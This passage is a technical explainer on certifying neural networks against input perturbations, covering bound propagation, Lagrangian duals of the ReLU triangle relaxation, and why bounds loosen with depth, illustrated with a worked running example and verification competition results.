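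Tuning the slope of the lower line doesn't help in the running example, because the ReLU has a negative coefficient and the calculation doesn't use that line. The bound stays at −0.3. With the pre-activation bounds held fixed, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the triangle linear program on any network, because the region between the chord and a single lower line contains the triangle. When the tuned bound is too weak, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases and applies the same procedure to each.

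### Time and memory

A backward pass for one margin takes about as much computation as running the network once. Most of the total computation goes into the pre-activation bounds, because every hidden neuron after the first layer needs its own passes. In a network with L hidden layers of n neurons, a neuron in layer k needs a pass through k − 1 earlier layers, which adds up to about nL(L − 1)/2 products of a row with a weight matrix. For six hidden layers of 256 neurons, this is 3,840 products, or twice that if the lower and upper bounds use different lines. Interval propagation needs about a dozen. α-CROWN repeats the passes at every step of the ascent and also has to differentiate through them.

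This still takes far less computation than linear programming. Weng and colleagues compared the two in 2018 on a single processor core, searching for the largest ε each method could certify. On a two-layer digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0308 in 156 milliseconds per image. A linear programming method certified 0.0339 but took 20.8 seconds. Across all comparisons, their algorithms were 33 to 14,000 times faster, and the certified radius was usually within about 10% of the linear programming result. The algorithms could handle networks of up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds.

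They also compared these radii with the exact ones on networks small enough for an exact solver. On a network with two layers of 20 neurons, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0309, and solving the linear programs in full raised this only to 0.0319. The exact average was 0.0777. Nearly all of the looseness on this network therefore came from the triangles rather than from the shortcut of using single lines.

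Graphics processors (GPUs) have since widened the speed advantage. The passes for all the neurons in a layer use the same weight matrices, so a GPU can stack their coefficients into one matrix and process them together. It can also batch many images, or many cases in a search. Exact linear programming still runs mostly on CPUs, and *Fit-LRP* (2026) names this lack of GPU support as an obstacle to larger systems.

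However, a tighter bound that takes longer to compute can sometimes make the whole search faster. *Fit-LRP* solves for the final linear bound exactly, which greatly reduced the number of cases the search had to examine. On some of the hardest problems, its method running on a CPU was faster than the leading GPU search. *GEAR* (2026), a solver for general non-linear optimisation, instead bounds each box of inputs more loosely, without a linear program, but can process thousands of boxes in one GPU step.

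On GPUs, memory is often a tighter limit than time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The weights took up about 4 GB. Bounding a batch of 2,048 inputs raised peak memory use to 26.8 GB, because the coefficients of the linear bounds also have to be stored.

They tried two ways of dividing the load between two GPUs. In the first, each GPU stored and processed half of every matrix, which cut the peak to 13.5 GB per GPU. In deeper networks, coordinating the halves exactly would have required a lot of communication, so they used intervals for some of the pre-activation bounds. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 on a four-layer digit classifier and by up to 792 on a six-layer one. The bounds were still valid, but margin bounds that are off by hundreds are too loose to certify anything.

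In the second, each GPU stored half of the weights but assembled each layer's full matrix when processing that layer. The bounds were identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

When α-CROWN runs inside a search, storing the slopes takes the most memory, and neither scheme reduces it. For every case, the search stores a separate slope for each neuron and each quantity being bounded. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the slopes took about 1.5 GB for a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights. Dividing the weights between GPUs did not reduce the memory used by the slopes, and they name dividing the slopes as the next step.

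### Network sizes in 2025 and 2026

Chiu and colleagues write that bound propagation scales to networks with millions of neurons. The annual verification competition ran all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and did so again in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in both years combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with a search over cases.

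The largest network in 2026 was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it, and three other tools proved at least 15. The properties covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Changing only a few pixels leaves many neurons stable, so these results don't show that networks of this size are generally easy to verify.

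Even on much smaller networks, α,β-CROWN left some queries unsettled within the limit of 100 seconds per query. On a Tiny ImageNet classifier with 3.6 million parameters, it proved 139 of 200 properties, found counterexamples to 38, and left 23 unsettled. On two CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it left 40 of 200 unsettled.

These results depend on the search as well as the bounds. One entrant, SuperSimple, shows roughly what propagation can do alone. It looks for a counterexample with PGD, then tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops if neither bound is good enough. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. The comparison somewhat understates what the bounds can do, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and took part in 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN.

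The results also varied widely between benchmarks. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties, one fewer than the winner. On the CIFAR-100 networks it proved none, while the winner proved 127. But that benchmark's designers had removed every property that plain CROWN could prove, so a method without a search was bound to do badly there.

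## The dual problem and certificates from any feasible point

A backward pass through the network gives a valid lower bound on the minimum of the triangle program without solving it. This works because every minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem in which any feasible point gives a lower bound on the original minimum. The backward pass produces one such point.

### Putting a price on a constraint

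The dual replaces each strict constraint with a term that raises the objective in proportion to any violation. Virginia Tech's course notes *Lagrange dual problem* compare this to a firm that can exceed a limit by paying a fixed price per unit, and can sell any unused part at the same price.

In the running example, the triangle program minimises 1.2 − x2 − h, and the constraint that matters is the chord, h ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5. Give the chord a price λ ≥ 0 and minimise

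1.2 − x2 − h + λ[h − 0.5(x1 − x2) − 0.5],

where x1, x2 and h can each take any value from 0 to 1. This expression is the Lagrangian. At any point that satisfies the chord constraint, the bracket is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is no higher than the original objective. Letting in points that violate the constraint can only lower the minimum further. The Lagrangian's minimum is therefore a lower bound on the triangle program's minimum for every λ ≥ 0, a fact known as weak duality.

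The new minimum is easy to find because no two variables are multiplied together. Each variable is set to 0 if its coefficient is positive and to 1 if it is negative.

| Price λ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.55 |
| 1 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 | −0.55 |
| 2 | −0.8 |

With λ = 0, the chord constraint has no effect and the result is the interval bound. With λ = 1, the result is −0.3, the minimum of the triangle program. With larger λ, the minimising point leaves slack in the chord constraint, which makes the multiplier term negative, so the bound falls again. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the highest bound.

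An inequality's multiplier cannot be negative, because a negative one would raise the Lagrangian at points that satisfy the constraint, and the argument above would fail. An equality's multiplier can have either sign, because its term is zero wherever the equality holds. Multipliers that satisfy these sign conditions and keep the Lagrangian's minimum finite are dual feasible.

A single set of dual-feasible multipliers is enough to certify the bound. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) explains, for convex relaxations in general, that anyone can check the bound by confirming that the multipliers are feasible and evaluating the dual objective, without trusting the solver that found them. In the example, setting λ = 1 turns the Lagrangian into 0.7 − 0.5x1 − 0.5x2, which is at least −0.3 on the square.

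### The dual of the triangle program

Wong and Kolter assign a dual variable to every constraint of the triangle program. Each neuron has a dual variable p_z, of either sign, for the equation that sets z equal to its weighted sum plus a constant. An unstable neuron has three more dual variables, all nonnegative: λ for the chord, μ for h ≥ 0 and τ for h ≥ z.

Only the priced constraints limit z and h here. If either had a non-zero coefficient in the Lagrangian, the minimum would be minus infinity, so both coefficients must cancel. To write down these conditions, let p_h measure how much the margin falls, at the current prices, when h rises by one unit. In the last hidden layer, p_h is minus the neuron's coefficient in the margin. In earlier layers, it is the sum of the next layer's prices p_z, each multiplied by the weight that connects the two neurons. The conditions are then

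p_h = λ − μ − τ and p_z = λu/(u − l) − τ.

The chord meets the triangle's lower sides only at the corners, where z equals l or u. Wong and Kolter therefore use either the chord's price or the prices of the lower sides for each neuron, never both. This gives a rule for computing p_z from p_h:

- If the neuron is always on, p_z = p_h.
- If it is always off, p_z = 0.
- If it is unstable and p_h is positive, the chord takes the whole price, and p_z = p_h · u/(u − l).
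- If it is unstable and p_h is negative, the lower sides share the price, and p_z = αp_h for some α between 0 and 1.

The free parameter α is the fraction of the lower constraints' total multiplier assigned to h ≥ z, with the rest assigned to h ≥ 0. Adding the two constraints in these proportions gives h ≥ αz, so α is the slope of the lower line in linear bound propagation. For the function ReLU(x) − 0.5x, whose best slope is 0.5, the dual splits the multiplier equally between the two constraints. Both bind because the minimum is at x = 0. Wong and Kolter expected such ties to be relatively rare, since they require z to be exactly 0.

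A single backward pass through the network now computes all the dual variables. Multiplying by the transposed weight matrix turns one layer's p_z into the previous layer's p_h, and the rule above turns p_h into p_z. Wong and Kolter call this the dual network and note that it is almost identical to backpropagation, which computes gradients during training. Backpropagation multiplies by 1 at a neuron that is on and by 0 at one that is off. The dual network does the same at stable neurons but multiplies by a fraction at unstable ones.

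At the input, the pass ends with one price per coordinate, collected in a list p_x. The bound on the margin is

J = constants − p_x·x0 − ε‖p_x‖₁ + Σ l·max(p_z, 0),

where x0 is the original input and the sum covers the unstable neurons. Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 states that maximising J over all the slopes α is the dual of the triangle program.

### The backward pass as one dual-feasible point

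In the running example, x2 affects the margin directly, but Wong and Kolter's form requires every input to pass through the hidden layer. Adding a second hidden neuron that outputs ReLU(x2) puts the example in this form. Because x2 is never negative, the neuron is always on and outputs x2 itself, so adding it changes nothing.

Raising either neuron's output by one unit lowers the margin by one, so p_h = 1 for both. The unstable neuron has u/(u − l) = 0.5, so its p_z = 0.5, while the stable one has p_z = 1. The dual value for x1 is 0.5. For x2 it is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, because x2 enters the first neuron with weight −1 and the second with weight 1.

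| Term of J | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | The margin's constant, minus each neuron's constant times its p_z | 1.2 |
| −p_x·x0 | The contribution of the original input | −0.5 |
| −ε‖p_x‖₁ | The most the adversary can gain by moving the input | −0.5 |
| Σ l·max(p_z, 0) | The cost of relaxing the unstable neurons | −0.5 |

The total is −0.3. The last term is p_h times the triangle's largest error, 0.5, and it is the whole relaxation gap in this example. Neurons with negative p_h add nothing to this term, though choosing their slopes poorly can still weaken the bound through p_x.

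These dual variables are 1 for the chord and 0 for both lower sides, which is the λ = 1 row of the earlier table. Here the backward pass finds the best dual point, but in a deeper network it usually does not. Salman and colleagues show that the pass sets each unstable neuron's p_z to maximise that neuron's own term in the dual objective, regardless of the effect on earlier layers. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) accordingly describes bound propagation as evaluating the dual at a suboptimal point. The bound is still valid because weak duality holds at any feasible dual point.

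Wong and Kolter set the slope of every unstable neuron to α = u/(u − l), as Fast-Lin does, rather than searching for good slopes. They compared the resulting bounds with exact solutions of the linear program and found the bounds extremely tight on a network trained to have a low bound, much tighter than on ordinary or random networks.

The formula for J also makes it easy to find the largest ε the method can certify. Wong and Kolter use Newton's method, which follows the slope at the current ε to the point where J should reach zero, and they needed five or six steps per image. In the running example, where J = 0.7 − 2ε, a single step from ε = 0.5 gives the exact answer, 0.35.

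The same derivation extends to other constraints and properties. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* adds dual variables for constraints that tie several neurons together, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar backward pass for properties that compare several runs of a network.

### Pricing the original problem

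The dual above is derived from a problem that loses information by replacing each ReLU with a triangle. But weak duality does not need the original problem to be convex. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, illustrate this with the problem of dividing n items into two groups to minimize an objective. It has 2^n possible answers, but its dual still gives a lower bound. So it seems possible to get a tighter bound by keeping the exact ReLU and attaching multipliers to it instead.

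*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach. It assigns one Lagrange multiplier to each equation h = ReLU(z) and another to each equation that defines z. Because these constraints are equalities, the multipliers can have either sign. The paper describes the problem as maximising a violation, which is the same as minimising the margin with the signs reversed.

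Once the equations have prices, nothing forces one neuron's values to agree with another's. The Lagrangian becomes a sum of separate small problems:

1. For each neuron, minimise p_z·z − p_h·ReLU(z) over z between l and u. This function is made of two straight pieces, so its minimum is at l, 0 or u, and three evaluations find it.
2. For each hidden output h that feeds another hidden layer, minimise a multiple of h between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The minimum is at one of the two ends.
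3. For the input, minimise a linear function over the perturbation set.

Every primal variable has finite bounds, so each of these minima is finite for any choice of multipliers. Every choice is therefore feasible, and the dual is an unconstrained maximisation.

In the running example, take p_h = 1, so that h cancels out of the Lagrangian. What remains is

1.2 + [p_z·z − ReLU(z)] + [−p_z·x1 − (1 − p_z)x2].

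For p_z between 0 and 1, the last bracket has its minimum of −1 at x1 = x2 = 1. The first bracket equals −p_z at z = −1, 0 at z = 0, and p_z − 1 at z = 1. The bound is therefore 0.2 minus the larger of p_z and 1 − p_z.

### Why the search can stop at any time

Dvijotham and colleagues improve the dual variables with a subgradient method, a version of gradient ascent that also works where the dual function isn't differentiable. Each step solves the small problems, measures how much their solutions differ, and adjusts each dual variable in proportion to the corresponding difference.

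Suppose the search starts at p_z = 0.1. The neuron's problem has the solution z = 1, but the input's problem has the solution (1, 1), where x1 − x2 = 0. Since z and x1 − x2 differ by 1, a step size of 0.2 raises p_z to 0.3, and then to 0.5. The bound improves from −0.7 to −0.5 and then to −0.3. If another step raises p_z to 0.7, the bound falls back to −0.5, but the search can keep the earlier bound of −0.3.

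Each of these numbers is a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, so a user can stop when time runs out or the bound becomes positive. The dual objective is also concave, so the search cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum. Dvijotham and colleagues contrast this with Wong and Kolter's backward network, where the optimisation is not convex.

Stopping early on the original, or primal, version of the relaxed problem does not guarantee a lower bound, because a point that satisfies the constraints may still be far above the minimum. For instance, the centre of the square with h = 0 satisfies the triangle constraints and has a margin of 0.7, but the true minimum is 0.2. Salman and colleagues give this as one reason to solve the dual when the relaxation has curved sides and a linear programming solver cannot handle it directly.

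Dvijotham and colleagues' approach also covers activations other than the ReLU. For a sigmoid or tanh neuron, the small problem still has only one variable, and they solve it with a formula. The perturbation set need not be convex, as long as minimising a linear function over it is easy. For example, if an adversary can change at most k inputs, the verifier only has to rank the inputs by how much harm each can do and add up the k largest effects. With a limit of 300 seconds per query, their bounds nearly matched the best attacks on image classifiers with smooth activations for changes of up to two brightness levels out of 255.

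### Why both duals give the same bound

In the example, dualizing the exact ReLU constraint gives a bound of at best −0.3, the same as the triangle program. Two theorems by Salman and colleagues show that these bounds are equal in general for feedforward networks with a convex perturbation set and fixed pre-activation bounds.

Their Theorem 4.1 states that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value (strong duality) if the functions bounding each activation from below and above have limited steepness between l and u. The triangle's sides satisfy this condition, since none has a slope above 1. Strong duality is a standard theorem for linear programs, so the result is new only for relaxations with curved sides, such as those of tanh and sigmoid.

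The usual proof of strong duality for curved constraints requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, which is known as Slater's condition. Such a point may not exist in a network. Suppose a neuron's weights are all zero and its constant is −1, but the verifier has only the loose bounds −1 and 1. Then z can only be −1, where the chord and the ReLU are both 0, so h must be 0 and cannot satisfy its inequalities strictly. Salman and colleagues avoid the condition by showing that a small loosening of the constraints lowers the relaxed minimum by at most a fixed multiple of the change. The optimal dual variables measure this sensitivity. In the running example, raising the chord by 0.01 lowers the bound by 0.01, which matches the chord's dual variable of 1.

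Theorem 4.2 states that the dual of the original non-convex problem has the same optimal value as the dual of the best layer-wise relaxation, which replaces each activation with the smallest convex region containing its graph. The theorem requires that no two outputs of an activation layer share an input. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers meet this condition, and so does max pooling, which outputs the largest value in each window, if the windows do not overlap. Dvijotham and colleagues had already proved the ReLU case by showing that their dual matches that of Ehlers's linear program.

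The two duals have the same maximum because the Lagrangian splits into a separate term for each neuron. For fixed multipliers, a neuron contributes the minimum of p_z·z − p_h·h over the pairs (z, h) on its graph. This expression is linear in z and h, so its minimum over the graph equals its minimum over the smallest convex region containing the graph. For a ReLU, the graph is the bent line and the region is the triangle. Replacing the line with the triangle therefore leaves every neuron's contribution unchanged, whatever the multipliers. Salman and colleagues prove that the duals are equal for general activations with the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, which relates a function to the greatest convex function below it.

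The example shows how the exact ReLU's advantage disappears. At the optimal dual variable, p_z = 0.5, the neuron's problem has two optimal solutions, z = −1 with h = 0 and z = 1 with h = 1. The solution to the input's problem is still (1, 1), which requires z = 0. Neither of the neuron's solutions agrees with this, but their average, z = 0 and h = 0.5, does. This average is the point on the chord where the triangle program reached its minimum. Dual variables can enforce agreement only on average, and averages of points on the ReLU's graph fill the triangle.

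Together, the theorems mean that, for fixed pre-activation bounds, a better dual solver can reach the triangle program's optimum faster but cannot improve on it. Bunel, De Palma and Desmaison (2020) present a faster method in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*. It obtained bounds comparable with those of standard solvers in a fraction of the time, and tighter bounds than earlier dual methods in the same time. De Palma and colleagues explain that the method searches a smaller set of values for the dual variables, which always contains the optimum. It can solve several hundred linear programs at once on one GPU, but its optimum is the same as that of Dvijotham and colleagues' method.

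Tighter pre-activation bounds raise the optimum because they shrink the triangles. But if those bounds also come from relaxing one neuron at a time, they have the same kind of limit, which Salman and colleagues found to be substantial on trained image classifiers. *(DNN)²* (2026) still describes it as an "inherent barrier". Overcoming it requires a problem that does not decompose into single neurons. For example, *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) replaces the separate interval for each neuron with a zonotope for the whole layer, which gives higher dual values but makes the dual harder to evaluate.

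## Why the bounds loosen as networks deepen

The running example has one unstable neuron and a relaxation gap of 0.5. A deeper network can have thousands of unstable neurons, and their errors compound because a verifier computes each layer's pre-activation bounds from relaxations of the earlier layers. Salman and colleagues attribute the looseness of the triangle program to three causes: intervals ignore the relationships between neurons in the same layer, every unstable neuron adds the error of its triangle, and loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next.

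### How errors pass from layer to layer

A verifier computes each neuron's lower and upper bounds separately, so, as Roth explains, each neuron gets its own worst-case perturbation. One input may bring the first neuron to its maximum, and a different input may do the same for the second. The intervals together form a box, which includes the point where both neurons are at their maximum even if no input reaches it. Interval propagation passes this whole box to the next layer. The triangle program keeps the weighted sums exact and so rules out many of the unreachable points, but the box still determines the size of every triangle.

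The triangles can cause large errors even in a shallow network. Salman and colleagues solved the triangle program in full for a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained on PGD attacks with ε = 0.1. The first layer's pre-activation bounds are exact, so no error could build up from one layer to the next. Yet the program's upper bound on the error rate under attack was 60.1%, while an exact solver with a one-hour limit placed the rate between 14.4% and 30.8%. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the program's bound was 61.6% and the solver's range was 16.3% to 34.4%. The second layer made little difference, although the two networks also differ in width.

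Extending the running example by one layer shows how relaxation error in one layer can cause more in the next. Suppose the margin, 1.2 − x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2), is now the pre-activation of a neuron in a second hidden layer. Its true range is 0.2 to 1.2, so the neuron is always on and needs no relaxation. But the triangle program gives a range of −0.3 to 1.2, so the verifier must treat the neuron as unstable. Relaxing it with a second triangle adds an error of up to 0.3 × 1.2/1.5 = 0.24. With the interval bounds, −0.8 to 1.2, the error could reach 0.48.

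Loose bounds also enlarge the triangles of neurons that really are unstable, which loosens the next layer's bounds. If the bounds prove that a neuron is off, the looseness does not pass through it, because its output is exactly 0 however loose its interval was.

A larger perturbation set starts this process with wider intervals. For an ordinarily trained digit classifier with two hidden layers, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.03 increased Salman and colleagues' triangle bound on the error rate from 26.4% to 65.7%, while the errors their exact solver could find rose only from 10.2% to 20.4%. Chiu and colleagues report that newer verifiers that add a search over cases also typically become less effective at larger radii, because the number of unstable neurons grows rapidly.

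### Geometric loss and functional loss

Chiu and colleagues divide the looseness of bound propagation into two parts. Geometric loss arises when the verifier encloses a layer's possible pre-activations in a larger, simpler set, such as a box. Functional loss arises when the linear function that replaces the ReLUs is looser than necessary on that set.

The running example has only geometric loss. In the version with two hidden neurons, the pre-activations are z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2. As the inputs range over the square, the pairs (z1, z2) fill a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Its bounding box has twice the area and includes the point (1, 1), which no input in the square produces because it would require x1 = 2.

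The margin is 1.2 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), and its minimum over the box is −0.8, at (1, 1). Replacing the unstable ReLU with its chord gives 0.7 − 0.5z1 − z2, which has the same minimum over the box, so there is no functional loss. Chiu and colleagues show that the functional loss is zero for any ReLU layer when α-CROWN uses the best slopes.

Substituting the inputs back in raises the bound to −0.3, because the verifier then minimises the linear function only over points that real inputs can reach. But the function still has to be valid on the whole box, including the unreachable half. If it had to be valid only on the parallelogram, the verifier could use the constant 0.2, which equals the true minimum. The entire gap of 0.5 therefore comes from requiring the function to be valid on the whole box.

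Boxes fit Euclidean perturbation sets especially badly. The box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 28 times as far. Chiu and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, with a Euclidean radius of 0.25. The classifier still labelled 98.5% of the images correctly under PGD attack, but α-CROWN certified none of them. A semidefinite method that retains more of each layer's shape certified 90.5%.

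A rounder input shape does not solve the problem for later layers, because each weight matrix stretches and rotates the set. If the verifier encloses a tilted ellipsoid in one aligned with the coordinate axes, the enclosure can be far too wide in the direction where the original is narrow. Chiu and colleagues show that it can be too wide by a factor equal to the condition number of the suitably rescaled weight matrix. The condition number is the matrix's largest stretch divided by its smallest. Their method keeps the weighted sums exact when it describes the next layer's pre-activations, so the only geometric loss in that description is carried over from the previous layer.

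### Ten layers without a ReLU

Intervals can be too wide even without a ReLU, as in the earlier example of a layer that computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Repeating this layer, with both initial inputs within ε of 0, shows how the error grows with depth.

Applying the layer twice gives 2x1 and 2x2, so the exact radius doubles every two layers and is 2^k ε after 2k layers. Interval propagation uses only the absolute values of the weights, so its radius doubles at every layer and is 4^k ε after 2k layers.

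| Layers | Exact radius | Interval radius | Interval too wide by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2ε | 4ε | 2 |
| 4 | 4ε | 16ε | 4 |
| 6 | 8ε | 64ε | 8 |
| 10 | 32ε | 1,024ε | 32 |

The first layer maps the square of inputs to a larger square standing on one corner. The intervals enclose this in an upright box with twice the area. The next layer transforms that box in the same way, and the intervals enclose the result in another upright box.

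Linear bound propagation gives the exact radius at every depth, because it multiplies the weight matrices together before it takes any absolute values. The factor of 32 is therefore a loss of interval propagation alone. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general formulas for a network of L linear layers with weight matrices W1 to WL:

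exact radius = |WL ⋯ W1|ε and interval radius = |WL| ⋯ |W1|ε.

The two radii agree when no contributions cancel. For two layers, Mao and colleagues prove that intervals are exact for every input box if and only if, for each input and output, all nonzero contributions along the paths between them have the same sign. Nonnegative weights meet this condition. In the example, x1 reaches the second output by two paths that contribute x1 and −x1, and the intervals do not account for this cancellation.

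The condition is restrictive. If the two layers combine into a 10-by-10 matrix and none of the weights or combined entries is zero, the signs in one row and one column, 19 of the 100, determine all the others.

Numerical analysts call this repeated enlargement the wrapping effect. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trace it to a 1966 book by Moore and rescale his example so that the true values shrink while the intervals grow. Each step multiplies a pair of numbers by a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), then adds half of a new input between −ε and ε to both. The matrix shortens every vector to about 85% of its length, so the pair stays within about 4.7ε of zero. But the interval calculation multiplies the radius by 1.2 and adds 0.5ε at every step, so the radius exceeds 22,000ε after 50 steps.

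### Width and depth in random networks

Mao and colleagues measure the looseness of intervals with a tightness ratio, the exact radius divided by the interval radius. A ratio of 1 means the intervals are exact. In the ten-layer example, the ratio is 1/32, or about 0.03.

They calculate the ratio for linear networks with random weights, as before training. The weights are independent and come from normal distributions with mean zero. For two layers with d neurons between them, the average exact radius divided by the average interval radius is

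τ(d) = √π Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large d this is close to √(π/(2d)), so tightness falls as one over the square root of the width. At width 500 it is about 0.056, which makes the intervals about 18 times too wide.

The square root comes from cancellation. Each input reaches each output by d paths, and each path's effect is the product of two random weights. These products have random signs, so they mostly cancel, and their sum typically grows only as √d. Interval propagation instead adds their absolute values, and that sum grows in proportion to d.

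The result for deeper networks follows from grouping the layers in pairs. Each pair loses at least the two-layer factor on average, and multiplying the pairs together cannot win it back. If the narrowest hidden layer has width d, a network of L layers therefore has

τ ≤ τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋,

where ⌊L/2⌋ is the number of complete pairs. Tightness thus falls at least exponentially with depth. For ten layers of width 500, the bound is 0.056 to the fifth power, so the average interval is at least 1.8 million times too wide. Mao and colleagues have also formalised their proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker.

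Rescaling the weights before training doesn't improve the tightness ratio, because it changes both radii by the same factor. Some methods choose the initial weights so that interval widths stay roughly constant from layer to layer. Mao and colleagues used such a scheme on a convolutional image classifier and found that the tightness ratio still fell exponentially with depth, although the interval loss hardly worsened. The relative error can therefore grow even when interval widths are stable.

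ReLUs improve the ratio slightly. In a random two-layer ReLU network, about half of the hidden neurons are off at any given input. This leaves half as many paths to cancel and raises the ratio by a factor that approaches √2 as the width grows. The result applies to perturbations so small that no neuron switches on or off. The evidence for deeper ReLU networks is experimental, and Mao and colleagues found the same trends with width and depth as in linear networks.

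The small-perturbation version of the ratio also isolates the error due to intervals, because no neuron switches and so there are no triangles to add error. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 classifier trained on PGD attacks with ε = 2/255, the ratio was 0.001. The intervals were therefore about a thousand times too wide even with no unstable neurons, a case in which linear bound propagation would have been exact. Training on interval bounds raised the ratio to 0.803.

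### Interval training with 3 to 13 layers

Training can make intervals much tighter, so it might compensate for the effect of depth. To test how far it does, Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, using interval bounds in the loss and ε = 2/255. They measured the share of training images that interval propagation could certify. They used training images to assess how well each network could fit the objective, rather than how well it would generalise.

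Certified training accuracy peaked at 7 layers and then dropped, although a deeper network can represent more functions and might be expected to fit the training images at least as well. Tightness fell rapidly up to 7 layers and rose again in deeper networks. Mao and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of stronger regularisation. In their view, keeping the intervals usable requires training to restrict the weights so heavily that the network fits the data less well.

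By contrast, widening a 7-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width kept raising its certified training accuracy, though by less and less. This fits the paper's theory, in which width reduces tightness only polynomially, while depth reduces it exponentially. Doubling the width of an interval-trained network raised its certified accuracy on test images only slightly, from 55.9% to 56.2%.

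The depth experiment does not prove that loose intervals caused the drop after 7 layers, because depth and tightness changed together and deeper networks can be harder to train for other reasons. The peak was also found with only one dataset, one value of ε and one training method, so it is not a general limit on how deep a network a verifier can certify.

### What depth does to tighter relaxations

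Linear bound propagation is exact in a linear network of any depth, so the exponential theorem does not carry over to it. It is also exact in a ReLU network if every neuron is stable under the computed bounds. The looseness of linear bounds therefore depends less on the number of layers than on how many neurons are unstable and how wide their intervals are. This helps explain why α,β-CROWN did better on the 16-layer VGG-16 than on some much smaller networks in 2026.

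Tighter relaxations still do not guarantee small errors. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) constructs networks on which even relaxations that constrain several neurons jointly have arbitrarily large errors, in absolute terms and relative to the true range. These networks are worst cases, so they do not show how quickly bounds loosen in a typical trained network.

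Recent experiments give some idea of how quickly the bounds loosen with depth, though none varies only the number of layers. In the GPU tests by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, replacing some of CROWN's pre-activation bounds with intervals worsened the results far more in a six-layer network than in a four-layer one. The two networks differed in other ways, but feedback between layers would produce this result.

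Xie and Alanwar tested this more directly with recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and apply the same layers at every step. Processing a long text is therefore like running a very deep network with repeated weights, except that a new input enters at each step. They trained small networks to classify film reviews, perturbed one token at various distances from the end of the review, and searched for the largest perturbation that each method could certify.

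In two common designs, the LSTM and the GRU, intervals lost almost all their precision within 16 steps. Over that distance, the median certified radius fell to at most 0.012% of its value for a token next to the end. In the median text, the effect of a small perturbation shrank from step to step, but the estimate from intervals grew.

At a distance of 64 steps, intervals certified nothing, and neither did CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the pre-activation bounds and linear bounds only for the final pass. Full CROWN's certified radius was still at least a tenth of its radius for an adjacent token on every text tested. Since CROWN-IBP and full CROWN differ in their pre-activation bounds, the collapse must come from those bounds rather than from the final relaxation. Full CROWN was slow, taking 160 to 181 seconds per bound, and Xie and Alanwar tested only 20 texts for each network.

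The same study shows that more steps don't always make intervals looser. Some recurrent layers multiply each stored value by a number between 0 and 1 and never mix the values with one another, so nothing cancels at this step. For networks with these layers, Xie and Alanwar compared the fall in the interval margin bound with the fall that the network's true sensitivity would produce for a tiny perturbation. The first was about 500 to 178,000 times the second, but lengthening the preceding text from 256 to 4,096 tokens multiplied this ratio by only 0.69 to 1.06.

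In networks that rotate their stored values, the factor was about 10^65 with boxes, even without any extra text. With discs, which keep their shape when they rotate, it stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 for texts of any length. Both calculations used the same weights and texts, so the difference came entirely from the shape used to enclose the values.

Zonotopes can follow rotations too, but they also loosen over many layers. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) reports tests on eight-layer networks that predict the next state of a physical system, such as a pendulum. Each prediction becomes the next input, so 20 time steps amount to 160 layers, over which the enclosing zonotopes diverged.

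One possible cause was that the verifier simplified the zonotope after every step to limit the number of line segments that define it. Allowing ten times as many segments made the zonotope about ten times smaller after 20 steps, but raising the limit beyond half its final value changed little. The simplification therefore explains only part of the growth. The remaining error probably comes from relaxing the activations, since applying the weighted sums to a zonotope adds no error.

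## Limits on what convex relaxations can prove

The single-neuron barrier is the best bound a verifier can reach when it relaxes each activation separately, as a function of that neuron's own pre-activation. For a ReLU network, the triangle program gives this bound if the pre-activation bounds also come from triangle programs, solved exactly layer by layer. Neither linear bound propagation nor a better dual solver can improve on it. In the running example, the barrier is −0.3, while the true minimum margin is 0.2.

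One could try to get around the barrier by rewriting the network as an equivalent one that is easier to bound, or by adding constraints that involve several neurons at once. Both approaches help in some cases but have proven limits.

### How much the barrier matters on trained networks

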